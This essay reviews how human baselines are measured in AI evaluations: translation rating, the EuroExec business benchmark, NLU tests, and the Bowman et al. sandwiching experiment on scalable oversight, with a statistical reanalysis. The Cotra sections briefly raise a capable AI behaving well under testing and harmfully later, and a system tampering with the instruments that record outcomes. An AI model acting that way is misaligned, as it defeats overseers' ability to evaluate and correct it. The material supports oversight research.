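Crowd workers did not always underrate human translations. In German, they ranked two of the human translations first and second, as the professionals did, but they underrated the third human translation, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing one as thoroughly as they could. It was correct but far from literal. The crowd workers ranked it fifth and it came last of ten in the competition's ranking, but both groups of professionals ranked it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. This preference leads raters to underrate the better of two answers when they can't follow it.

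The crowd workers also gave higher scores. For translations from Chinese into English, their average scores for the ten versions ranged from 4.83 to 5.11 out of 6, while the professionals' ranged from 3.89 to 4.34. Noise easily hides differences as small as those between the crowd workers' averages, especially when each passage gets only one rating.

Professional raters also differ in how harshly they judge. Of the six who marked errors in the translations from Chinese, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per passage and the harshest gave 6.27. That gap is wider than the one between the best human translation (3.43) and the best machine translation (5.03). It had little effect on the comparison because each professional rated all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh rater was harsh on both people and machines. If one rater had scored the human versions and another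 the mach 

ine versions, the difference in their harshness could have decided the result.

Professional ratings cost more, so Freitag and colleagues estimated how many are needed to come close to the ranking from their full data. Their estimate was 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese.

### Translation since then

WMT has since switched to professional translators who see the original text, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). The paper's own experiment used crowd workers again, to rate German-to-English translations from 2022. These workers still marked down human translations that departed from the reference and favoured literal machine translations.

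The 2026 evaluation was far larger than any of the tests above. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems. In the same year's competition, one team used an automatic metric to rank the entries, including two kinds of human translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that translations that people made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 across seven language pairs. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3 across six pairs, better than any machine on its own. In Microsoft's test eight years earlier, the corrected translations had scored slightly lower than those made from scratch.

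No person judged quality in that ranking, and the team behind it points out that the metric may simply reward polish, which only human judgements can settle. *REBEAL* (2026), which places the human references from several WMT campaigns among the competing systems, goes further and claims in its subtitle that human references are "no longer the best translation". Machines may well beat many of them now, but a reference is whatever translation the organisers happened to obtain, and Microsoft's system had already beaten one in 2018. Showing that machines have surpassed translators would require knowing how good the translators were, how long they had and whether they could use machine translation themselves.

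### Experts who set the questions

Raters can check a translation against the original text, but they have no such reference for a recommendation to a company's board. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 413 business questions and concluded that the models fall far short of experts. They chose their raters carefully, but their choice of human competitor may make the gap look larger than it is.

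Researchers at Sovrano AI selected 47 people with professional experience in European finance, marketing, business or product management. These experts wrote questions based on cases they had worked on, and for each question they wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts in the field then graded every answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as reasoning and clarity, went through the checklist, and ranked all the answers by preference. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

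An answer "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model, solved 56.9% of the 413 questions. For 33 of them, the author of the question also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts graded blind among the models' answers. The human answers solved 92.4%. Setting that figure beside the 56.9% would be misleading, because the model did worse on the 33 questions than on the full set. On those 33, the results were:

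| Measure | Expert's answer | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Average quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first of seven | 74.2% | 9.1% |

The gap between the human and model answers is very large on the checklist but modest on quality. One likely reason is that the same person wrote the checklist and the human answer, while the models answered without seeing the checklist. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain asks for a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. The checklist requires the memo to address the political risk of job cuts, which isn't mentioned in the question, and to break down investment year by year. An experienced consultant might leave out both and still write a good memo.

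The pass mark then widens the gap, because an answer that falls just short of the required 60% of the checklist counts as unsolved, the same as one that meets none of it. Fable 5 met 54.8% of the checklist on average, not far below the pass mark.

The questions were designed to be hard for machines, but nobody removed those that were easy for people. Before accepting a question, the researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it and a second model check the answer against the checklist. If the answer met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Each question took about 30 attempts.

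Such a filter can make a machine look worse than a person of equal ability. Suppose each solves 80% of all questions, and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the questions the machine fails, the machine's score drops to zero, while the person still solves 80%. EuroExec's filter was milder, since it used a weaker model than those under test and allowed partial success. But models often fail on the same questions, so the filter would have lowered the stronger models' scores too.

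The preference rankings are better evidence for the experts. The graders ranked the human answer first of seven in about three-quarters of cases, and the researchers found its lead over every model statistically significant. The graders had already worked through the checklist, which may have influenced them. Even so, the rankings support a narrower claim, that on questions chosen because machines find them hard, specialists who know the case and write their best answer produce work that other specialists prefer to the models' answers. The rankings don't show how the models compare with an ordinary manager who has an afternoon to write the memo.

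Expert graders also disagreed a good deal. Arnal and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly two graders ranked the same answers. Tau averaged 0.34, so, ties aside, two experts ordered a given pair of answers the same way about 67% of the time. For rankings based on the checklist, it was 0.43, or about 72%.

Two experts graded a model's memo on the Italian expansion. One gave it 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4 on the five qualities, and the other gave it 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Yet they nearly agreed on the checklist, scoring the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. A checklist makes experts more consistent by narrowing what they judge, but it also gives whoever writes it more influence over the result.

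The models' ranking hardly depended on who graded them. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders produced almost the same ranking, except that the harshest could not separate the top two models. As with the translators, the graders' severity affected the scores more than the ranking.

The researchers also had another language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade everything. Its rankings matched individual experts' rankings more closely (a tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' rankings matched each other. Arnal and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove it judges better. It exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 an average quality of 4.54 where people gave 4.14, and Mistral Large, the weakest model, 2.72 where people gave 3.04. These wider gaps made its rankings less noisy than any one expert's, and less noise is enough to raise agreement.

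### The people behind a human baseline

The human competitors in EuroExec had every advantage, but those on tests of language understanding have often had few. Researchers usually hire some people to take the test and publish their score as the "human baseline", which later readers treat as a measure of how well humans in general perform. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on the leaderboard of GLUE, a collection of language tests that preceded SuperGLUE.

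*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi and colleagues) describes how Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a human baseline for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, an annotator might decide whether "Women are poorly represented in parliament" follows from a statement that Pacific parliaments have very few women. Paid annotators practised on 20 examples and qualified if they got at least 65% right. Five of them then judged each of 500 test questions, and their majority vote was right 93.6% of the time. The best machine later scored 96.0%.

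Such a baseline probably understates what people can do. These annotators had learned the task from 20 examples and a set of guidelines, while developers had trained the leading systems specifically for such tasks. The machine's higher score shows that it outscored the combined vote of briefly trained workers, but not that it understood sentences better than a careful reader. The vote was probably more accurate than the average worker, though, so the comparison was not entirely unfair to people.

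Pay and motivation vary as much as training. The organisers of SuperGLUE paid workers $23.75 an hour for six of its tasks, but workers on another, a reading test called ReCoRD, earned about $3.60. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the machines' lead on that test. They could not show this because nobody paid a second group more to answer the same questions.

Some of the answers counted as human errors on these tests are mistakes in the answer key, as with the question about shower gel. In MultiRC, another reading test, people scored 81.8 and the best machine 89.6. One of its questions asks which factors change the motion of a moving object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A machine might outscore an attentive person here by picking up patterns in how the test's writers worded and labelled the answers.

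Models can score well on some tests by using patterns in the wording. In several collections of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because words such as "not" in the second often revealed the answer. Leaked answers also raise models' scores. On a test called WebQuestions, one model correctly answered 76% of the questions it had already seen in training, but under 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. A person taking the same test has to know the answer, so the two scores measure different abilities.

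The human score can be too uncertain to support a comparison even when the test is sound. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, people scored 89.0% on a sample of 100 questions, and the best machine scored 92.4% on the whole test. With a sample that small, the human score could easily be six points too high or too low, so the machine's 3.4-point lead might be due only to which questions were sampled.

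Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that researchers train and pay annotators properly, give them the same questions as the machines, and report who the annotators were, how they were chosen and how their answers were combined. They also ask researchers to publish every individual answer. Anyone could then calculate the average, the majority vote and the best annotator's score, and see which of these the machine has passed.

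## The Bowman et al. experiment

To test whether people can supervise a machine that surpasses them, a researcher has to find out when the machine was wrong, and its supervisors can't reliably tell him. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called sandwiching, in which people less able than a model supervise it and people more able than the model check the result at the end. Nobody had yet tried it when Bowman and colleagues began the experiment they published in November 2022.

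### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies. She thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text, so it might answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user would. People who knew less about medicine would have to get the model's best advice out of it and work out whether they had succeeded.

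She wanted tasks such as giving advice or summarising research, which have no simple automatic measure of quality, so she left out games such as Go, where the rules determine the score. In one of her examples, people fluent in English and French train a model to translate. People who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, then try to get equally good translations from it. They may use other models to explain difficult terms, or divide the work among many people. But their method must not depend on the researchers' knowledge of the subject, because it is meant to work one day without any experts.

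### Early objections

Some readers thought sandwiching was too close to ordinary product development. Cotra replied that a company would hire the best overseers it could find and choose tasks that were easy to supervise, while sandwiching deliberately does the opposite.

A more serious objection was that a capable system might behave well during testing and cause harm later, when it was no longer supervised in the same way. Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to detect this, but argued that the same was true of most other practical research. She added that milder forms of this behaviour would probably appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them. She also thought that much of the risk from AI came from more ordinary failures.

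One critic expected the most impressive results to come from models that merely looked good to their supervisors. He insisted that training use no data from the experts, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this more. He also doubted that the problem could be solved without new theory. He compared it to that of a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and whose lawyer doesn't know what he wants. He argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

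Cotra thought nobody yet knew how hard the AI version was, because few people had worked on it. She also hoped that dividing up a decision would help. Someone choosing where to live could have one helper examine a neighbourhood's safety, another its prices, and so on, and then combine their reports. She acknowledged that this depends on being able to split a question into parts small enough for someone to judge.

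Another critic pointed out that sandwiching needs experts who agree on what a good answer is. Experts may agree about medical advice, but they often disagree about moral questions. Cotra doubted that moral questions were a separate category, and thought the evaluators' difficulty in telling what was going on mattered more. That doesn't fully answer the objection, which applies well beyond morality. The business experts in EuroExec ranked a given pair of answers the same way only about two-thirds of the time. When radiologists disagree about an X-ray, there is no clear expert verdict to compare the supervisors' work against.

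### Three parties and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure with three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and act in good faith but lack the knowledge or skill to do it reliably or to check the model's work. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it. The expert evaluators can judge the work but take no part until the end. The participants also may not use anything experts have written, such as a medical textbook.

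The researchers call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as training it on a moderate number of good examples, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does badly when simply asked to do the task.

The procedure has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the participants keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the result to improve the oversight method, then run the inner loop again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on their first attempt without any input from the experts. The participants' decision to stop is critical because they have to judge how good the model is without anyone to tell them.

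The researchers relaxed this procedure in two ways. First, they kept the model fixed, so participants could only chat with it to help them answer questions, not improve it. The researchers argue that success would still be nearly as good evidence as in the full procedure, because the answers that people and model produced together could later be used to train the model. Second, they replaced the experts with published answer keys. This made the experiment much easier to run, but it limited the questions to those with a definite answer and left unknown how well an expert could have done with the same model.

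### The questions and the people who answered them

The MMLU questions come mostly from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. One question was whether a deed clause limiting construction to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres is an easement or a negative covenant. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested people on MMLU questions before.

The second test, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 words. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five minutes per question. With enough time, they could probably have answered most of the questions, since QuALITY is meant for educated adults fluent in English. The two tests therefore correspond to the two difficulties described at the start, lack of knowledge for MMLU and lack of time for QuALITY.

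Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers excluded one person's results from each task because that person did so well alone. One scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and one scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best score, so the model was not more capable than they were. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

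The published human results come from the remaining eight participants. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different 100 without the model, the web or any other resource. For each question, they chose an answer and a confidence level of 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and then saw the correct answer. When using the model, they could restart the conversation from scratch at any time.

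The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers had trained it to be helpful using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers also tested it alone on many more questions. They asked it directly, then gave it five solved examples first, and finally had it write out its reasoning 20 times and kept the version that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest.

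### Accuracy with and without the model

The researchers report the four participants' average accuracy on each task and the accuracy of their combined vote. They weighted the vote by confidence. If a participant chose an answer with 60% confidence, that answer received a probability of 0.6, and the other three answers shared the rest equally, 0.133 each. The researchers multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each answer and picked the answer with the highest product. They counted 100% confidence as 99% to avoid multiplying by zero.

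This rule gives a lot of weight to certainty. Suppose three people choose A with 60% confidence and the fourth is certain of B. The product for A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.0033, or about 0.0007. For B it is 0.133 × 0.133 × 0.133 × 0.99, or about 0.0023, so B wins. A participant who chooses 25% has no influence, because all four answers get the same probability.

The table gives all the results in percent. Calibration error, explained below, measures how far people's confidence is from their accuracy, so a lower number is better.

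| Who answered | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: calibration error | QuALITY: accuracy | QuALITY: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model, after five examples | 61.9 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
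| Average person with the model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| Four people voting, with the model | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

With the model's help, the average person gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and beat the model's best score by about ten points on both. All eight participants scored above 71% with assistance.

On MMLU, the model outscored the average participant but only matched the vote of four people working without its help, so whether the test met the conditions for sandwiching depends on whether the supervisor is the individual or the group. On QuALITY, the model outscored both. Voting hardly helped people there, perhaps because nobody had read the whole story and they had little knowledge to combine, whereas on MMLU one person may know some law and another some chemistry.

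The 90% expert score for MMLU is also less reliable than the table suggests. The test's creators guessed how a committee of experts would do, and nobody had measured it. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who answered together without a time limit.

The participants probably beat the model partly because they could tell its good answers from its bad ones, but their questions were also better than the researchers' standard prompts. The researchers say that fairly simple ways of questioning the model got it to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone. The ten-point lead therefore combines better judgement with better prompting, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

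### What the participants knew about their own reliability

Oversight is meant to produce answers that people have good reason to trust, so the participants also needed to know when they were right. To measure this, the researchers grouped the answers by confidence level and compared each level with the share of its answers that were correct. If people were right 39% of the time when they chose 42% confidence, the error at that level was three percentage points. Calibration error is the average of these differences over the five levels.

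The model's help reduced calibration error from 17 to 7 on QuALITY but raised it from 6 to 12 on MMLU, where the assisted vote had the highest error, 18. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% to 75% as accuracy rose from 48.6% to 76.8%, so people who had been underconfident ended up about as confident as they were accurate. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 75.4%, which left people overconfident.

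One plausible reason is that QuALITY participants could check what the model told them by searching the story for a quotation. MMLU participants could check it only against their own knowledge and the model's other answers.

The panel's overconfidence is clearest in the answers it was surest of. On MMLU, the assisted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, it did so on 89 questions, and 88% were correct. At 99% accuracy, the panel would have made about one mistake on these questions in each test, but it made 16 on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY.

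The panel made 22 mistakes on MMLU, and almost three-quarters of them were among its most confident answers. A supervisor who asked experts to review only the doubtful answers would have sent them 16 questions and caught six of the mistakes. On QuALITY, the supervisor would have sent them 11 questions and caught three of the 14 mistakes.

The way the researchers combined the answers probably contributed to this. They multiplied the participants' probabilities, which treats the participants as independent sources. If four people choose the same answer at 80% confidence, that answer gets more than 99.9% once the products for the four possible answers are rescaled to add up to 100%. But all four had consulted the same model. If it had misled them all in the same way, their agreement was much weaker evidence than multiplying the probabilities implies.

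Voting also added less on MMLU when people had the model's help (2.6 points) than when they didn't (8.8 points). One would expect this if the model made their mistakes more alike, but on QuALITY voting added more with help than without. All these differences come from only four people per task.

### How people got good answers out of a poor assistant

On MMLU, the participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking the whole question. One explained that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". The participant with the question about the deed first described the case without listing the possible answers, and the model called the clause a restrictive covenant, which was not an option. The participant restarted the conversation, asked what each of the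 four legal terms meant, then restarted again and gave the model the case with all four answers. This time it correctly chose a negative covenant.

Participants also turned each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between, so that the model could not stick to an earlier mistake. If its replies contradicted each other, they knew that at least one was wrong. The model readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also went along with participants' misunderstandings. On average, the MMLU conversations had 10.9 turns and two restarts.

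The QuALITY conversations were shorter, averaging 6.3 turns with hardly any restarts, probably because of the time limit. The most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then search for it in the text. Even when the model paraphrased, it often included a distinctive word that people could search for. The model was least useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to make things up.

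One participant asked the model about a story in which a space patrolman called Dennis spends a night in a pleasure palace. When the participant asked for an excerpt showing what this had cost Dennis, the model quoted a passage about a letter and a dancer that did not contain the answer. When the participant asked whether anyone had mugged Dennis, the model said yes and then described how he captured a pirate. The participant still chose the right answer.

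The same methods could fail when the model never gave the right answer. One MMLU question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked about two of the answers separately, restarting each time, as others had found helpful. The model rejected both. In one reply it called democratic leadership the most productive, and in the next it ranked "participative" leadership above both authoritarian and democratic leadership. The replies contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong, but the participant couldn't tell from this which answer was right. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the answer in the key was authoritarian, which the model had explicitly rejected.

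### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Bowman and colleagues did not claim that chatting with a model is an adequate way to supervise more capable models. They gave six reasons, beginning with the two relaxations. The experiment used multiple-choice questions with definite answers, which are unlike most work that needs supervision, and nobody tried to use what participants learned from the model to improve it.

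The second reason is that the participants saw the correct answers, so they never had to decide for themselves when a method had become reliable enough to use. The researchers call this decision one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight. In later studies, the researchers planned to let people practise on a different task instead.

They also thought the model probably contained knowledge that it would not produce when asked directly. Extracting this knowledge might require other incentives for the model, or tools for examining its internal workings.

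The fourth reason is that the researchers removed the two best performers. They considered this unavoidable, because a sandwiching experiment needs people who are less able than the model. But the model is least likely to help people who do very well alone, so leaving them out makes it harder to see where assistance fails.

One of the remaining two reasons is that participants sometimes gave wrong answers with great confidence after accepting plausible but false claims from the model, so the method can't be relied on when much is at stake. The other is that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had to some extent learned this task from its training text. Scalable oversight matters most for tasks that differ more from what a model was trained to do.

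### Using a better model, or discovering that it is better

Participants saw the answer after each question, which gave them a track record for the model. Goldman considers a track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. Someone who had just accepted the model's arithmetic and lost the point could be more careful the next time. By the end, a participant had up to 100 examples of where the model was reliable. A rater who supervises a model on questions that nobody can answer gets no such feedback.

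The researchers checked whether the feedback had taught people much. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first, but the average improvement was only 0.7%, so they probably did not improve steadily. They may still have learned what they needed from the first ten or twenty questions, and the study had no comparison group that worked without seeing the answers.

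The instructions given to the QuALITY participants before they began said that if they just asked the assistant for the answer, "it'll get less than three quarters right", and that the researchers wanted to see whether people could reach 80% or 90%. They also said that five minutes would usually be too short to read the story, and that participants would have to ask the assistant for help. They suggested asking for quotations and restarting the conversation, so the participants did not discover all their methods themselves. The MMLU participants received slightly different instructions.

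Participants who read this knew that the model could help them but that they needed to check its answers. In ordinary use, people have to work that out for themselves, and the studies described earlier suggest that they often get it wrong. If the instructions had called the model nearly perfect, or had said nothing about its accuracy, people might have accepted more of its mistakes. The experiment can't show this, because everyone on the same task had the same instructions and feedback.

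The researchers also did not report asking participants whether the model was better than they were. Participants stated their confidence in each answer, but did not estimate how many questions they or the model would get right alone. The researchers learned from the answer keys that the model was better than the average participant. The study therefore tested whether people can make good use of a better model, and the answer was a qualified yes. It did not test whether people can discover that the model is better.

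To test whether people can recognise a model that outperforms them, an experiment would give some participants a model that was better than they were and others an equally fluent model that was worse. Participants would not see the correct answers or be told how accurate the model was, and at the end they would estimate their own score and the model's. If the two groups rated their models about the same, praise for the better model would not be evidence that participants had recognised it as better.

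### When no expert is left above the model

Models now match or exceed expert scores on tests of this kind, so sandwiching experiments that use them no longer have experts who outscore the model to check the result.

The change is easiest to see on yes/no questions with independent errors. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a model 66% of the time, roughly as on MMLU in 2022. Only the expert is right on 30.6% of questions (0.9 × 0.34), and only the model is right on 6.6% (0.1 × 0.66). They therefore disagree on about 37% of questions, and the expert is right in 82% of those cases. If the model improves to 95%, they disagree on only 14% of questions, and the model is right in 68% of those cases, so an evaluator who still marked every disagreement as the model's mistake would usually be wrong.

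Answer keys remain usable after models surpass the experts, so researchers can still run the simplified version on MMLU to the extent that the key is correct. But the main result of the 2022 experiment, the accuracy of people working with the model, would no longer measure supervision in the same way. If a participant reviews all the model's answers, corrects 60% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly changes 10% of the right ones, a model that is right 66% of the time ends up with a score of about 80%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same rates of correction and error lower the score to 88.5%, because far more of the answers are right to begin with. A participant who accepted every answer would score 95% without supervising the model.

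Researchers would have to measure how many of the model's mistakes people catch and how many of its right answers they reject, instead of how often people are right with its help. That takes far more questions, because the best version of the 2022 model made about 34 mistakes in a set of 100, but a model that is right 95% of the time would make only about five.

Sandwiching remains possible where experts are still ahead of the model, as they seem to be on some of the business questions in EuroExec. Researchers can also recreate the gap between supervisors and the model by restricting the supervisors, as Bowman and colleagues did with the time limit on QuALITY. For example, they could show each person only a short piece of a document that the model gets in full. Researchers can still get a trustworthy answer this way, since anyone can check it by reading the whole document. But this method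 imitates people who lack time or access better than it imitates people who could study the material for a week and still not understand it.

Cotra anticipated models that would surpass the experts. For a model that picks stocks better than any analyst, she suggested training one version on feedback from top analysts and another on feedback from ordinary people, with both groups using the best available aids. If the aids make up for the ordinary people's lack of expertise, the two versions should behave alike, but they would also do so if the aids misled both groups in the same way. She also suggested comparing the model with one trained on what stock prices had actually done a year later. However, she thought it dangerous to depend on such outcomes in the long run, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the instruments that record them.

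Her broader hope was that methods that had worked on several subjects, and for supervisors of different ability, would keep working when a model moved from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. She saw no particular reason for them to fail at that point. The 2022 experiment offers little evidence either way, since it tried one simple method with one model that scored well below experts on both tests.

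## How much four raters and a hundred questions can show

Bowman and colleagues published averages that chance could have moved a long way. With four other people or another 100 questions, the 18-point gain on MMLU might have been 10 points or 25. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed so that over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The confidence intervals and significance tests below for the 2022 experiment are recalculations from the paper's averages and do not come from the paper itself.

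### Two samples in one experiment

The experiment used a sample of people, four per task after the exclusions, and a sample of questions, 100 in each condition. Anyone who wants to know how such people would do on such questions in general has to allow for luck in both. If every rater answers every question, the variance of the average score is

(rater variance)/*R* + (question variance)/*I* + (interaction variance)/(*R*·*I*),

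where *R* is the number of raters and *I* the number of questions. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Rater variance reflects how much people differ in ability, and question variance how much questions differ in difficulty. Interaction variance covers the rest, such as a rater who knows chemistry but no law, and plain luck on single answers. Only *R* divides the rater variance, so more questions never shrink that term.

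Suppose the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for raters' abilities and 30 points each for questions and for the interaction. These are guesses, but their squares (25, 900 and 900) add up, as they should, to the total variance of right-or-wrong answers at 76% accuracy, about what the participants achieved with the model's help. For four raters and 100 questions, the formula gives 6.25 + 9 + 2.25 = 17.5. The square root, 4.2 points, is the standard error, or how far such an average typically falls from the true value.

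| Raters | Questions | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 4 | unlimited | 2.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

The sample of questions also limits what a study can show, however many raters it has. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, show that when everyone responds to the same items, adding participants improves a study only up to a ceiling, which is set by the sample of items and may be low. In the example, an unlimited number of raters answering 100 questions would still leave a standard error of 3 points.

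Researchers often ignore one of the two samples. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe a memory researcher who averages each person's score over a list of words and then treats only the people as a sample, although other words might have given a different result. Citing a 1973 paper by Clark, they warn that such analyses produce far too many false discoveries. In simulations reported in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the rate of false discoveries in extreme cases was at least ten times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5% would produce a false discovery at least half the time.

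### The same people with other questions

The calculation is simplest if we treat only the questions as a sample. With the model's help, the four MMLU participants' combined vote was right on 78 of 100 questions. The standard error of a share *p* of *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100), or 4.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 70% to 86%. The vote's lead of 12.4 points over the model's best score therefore has an interval of roughly 4 to 21 points.

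The model answered the full validation set, the part of the test from which the researchers drew the 100 questions, so chance affected its score much less. The exact size of that set hardly affects the interval, which would still be about 4 to 21 with 1,500 questions and about 3 to 22 with only 500.

| Difference in accuracy, in points (recalculated 95% interval) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with the model, minus the model's best score | 12.4 (4 to 21) | 19.1 (12 to 26) |
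| Average person with the model, minus without | 18.2 (5 to 31) | 28.2 (15 to 41) |
| Vote with the model, minus vote without | 12.0 (−0.3 to 24) | 36.0 (24 to 48) |

The middle row shows the widest possible intervals, calculated as if all four raters were right and wrong on exactly the same questions. In that case, four raters would give no more information about the questions than one. Even these intervals exclude zero, and the true ones are narrower.

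The MMLU vote is the exception. If the model had added nothing to the panel's accuracy, chance would have produced a difference of 12 points or more, in either direction, about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the experiment did not show that the model made the panel more accurate on MMLU, although it did show this for the average member.

Part of the weakness comes from using different questions in the two conditions. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test, the standard method for comparing two systems on the same questions. It uses only the questions on which exactly one of them is right:

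χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*),

where *b* counts the questions that only the first gets right and *c* those that only the second gets right. Suppose one panel with help and another without had answered the same 100 MMLU questions and scored 78 and 66. If only the first panel was right on 18 questions and only the second on 6, χ² is 144 ÷ 24, or 6, and chance would produce a value that large about 1.4% of the time. The scores are the same as before, but the difficulty of the questions now cancels out. The researchers could have used this test for the panel's lead over the model, because the model's full set included the panel's 100 questions.

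### Other people with the same questions

Four people give only a rough idea of how much people differ, so statisticians replace the 1.96 with a larger multiplier. It is 3.18 for four people, 2.26 for ten and 2.05 for thirty. If the four participants' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, their average would be uncertain by 3.18 × 5 ÷ √4, or about 8 points in each direction. The range for the average assisted participant on MMLU would then be 67% to 83%, with the lower end just above the model's best score of 65.6%.

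Bowman and colleagues don't give individual scores, but they report that everyone scored above 71% with the model's help. Four scores above 71 that average 75.4 can't have a standard deviation of more than about 9 points, so 5 is a reasonable middle value. At 9, the uncertainty would grow to about 14 points, which is more than the average person's 9.8-point lead over the model. Allowing for both other people and other questions, with the spreads from the earlier example, gives an interval of about 1 to 19 points for that lead.

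The evidence that people improved with the model's help is stronger. Each participant worked both with and without the model, so differences in ability largely cancel out, and the result depends on how much the gains varied from person to person. If each person counts as one observation, the average gain would be statistically significant unless the individual gains had a standard deviation above 11 points on MMLU or about 18 points on QuALITY.

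Counting how many participants beat the model avoids guessing at the spread of scores. All eight participants, working with the model, beat its best score. If comparable people each had only an even chance of doing so, all eight would succeed in one experiment in 256, and all four on a single task would succeed in one in 16. The 95% interval for the share of such people who would beat the model is 63% to 100% using all eight participants, and 40% to 100% using one task alone. These figures slightly overstate the evidence, because the four people on each task answered the same questions, and an easy set would have helped them all.

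### The two people left out

Sandwiching requires supervisors less able than the model, but dropping the best performer in each group means the averages cover only people selected for scoring lower. If the dropped participants are included, the unassisted average rises from 57.2% to about 62.6% on MMLU ((4 × 57.2 + 84) ÷ 5) and from 48.6% to about 56.7% on QuALITY. The model's lead over the average person shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.0 on MMLU and from 18.3 to 10.2 on QuALITY.

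A single outlier among five people also makes the average much less certain. Even if the other four had scored the same, the interval around 62.6% would run from about 48% to 77%, and the one around 56.7% from about 34% to 79%. The model's best scores, 65.6% and 66.9%, are inside these ranges, so five people are too few to show whether the model surpassed the average person Surge AI might have recruited. It did surpass the average of the remaining four, partly because the researchers had removed the person it did not surpass.

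Luck is a poor explanation for the two high scores, because 84% on 100 questions is more than five standard errors above 57%. It is less clear how common such people are, since two in ten is compatible with a population share anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The two also had different talents. A developer who hired supervisors without testing them first might find that almost none of them beat the model, or that half do.

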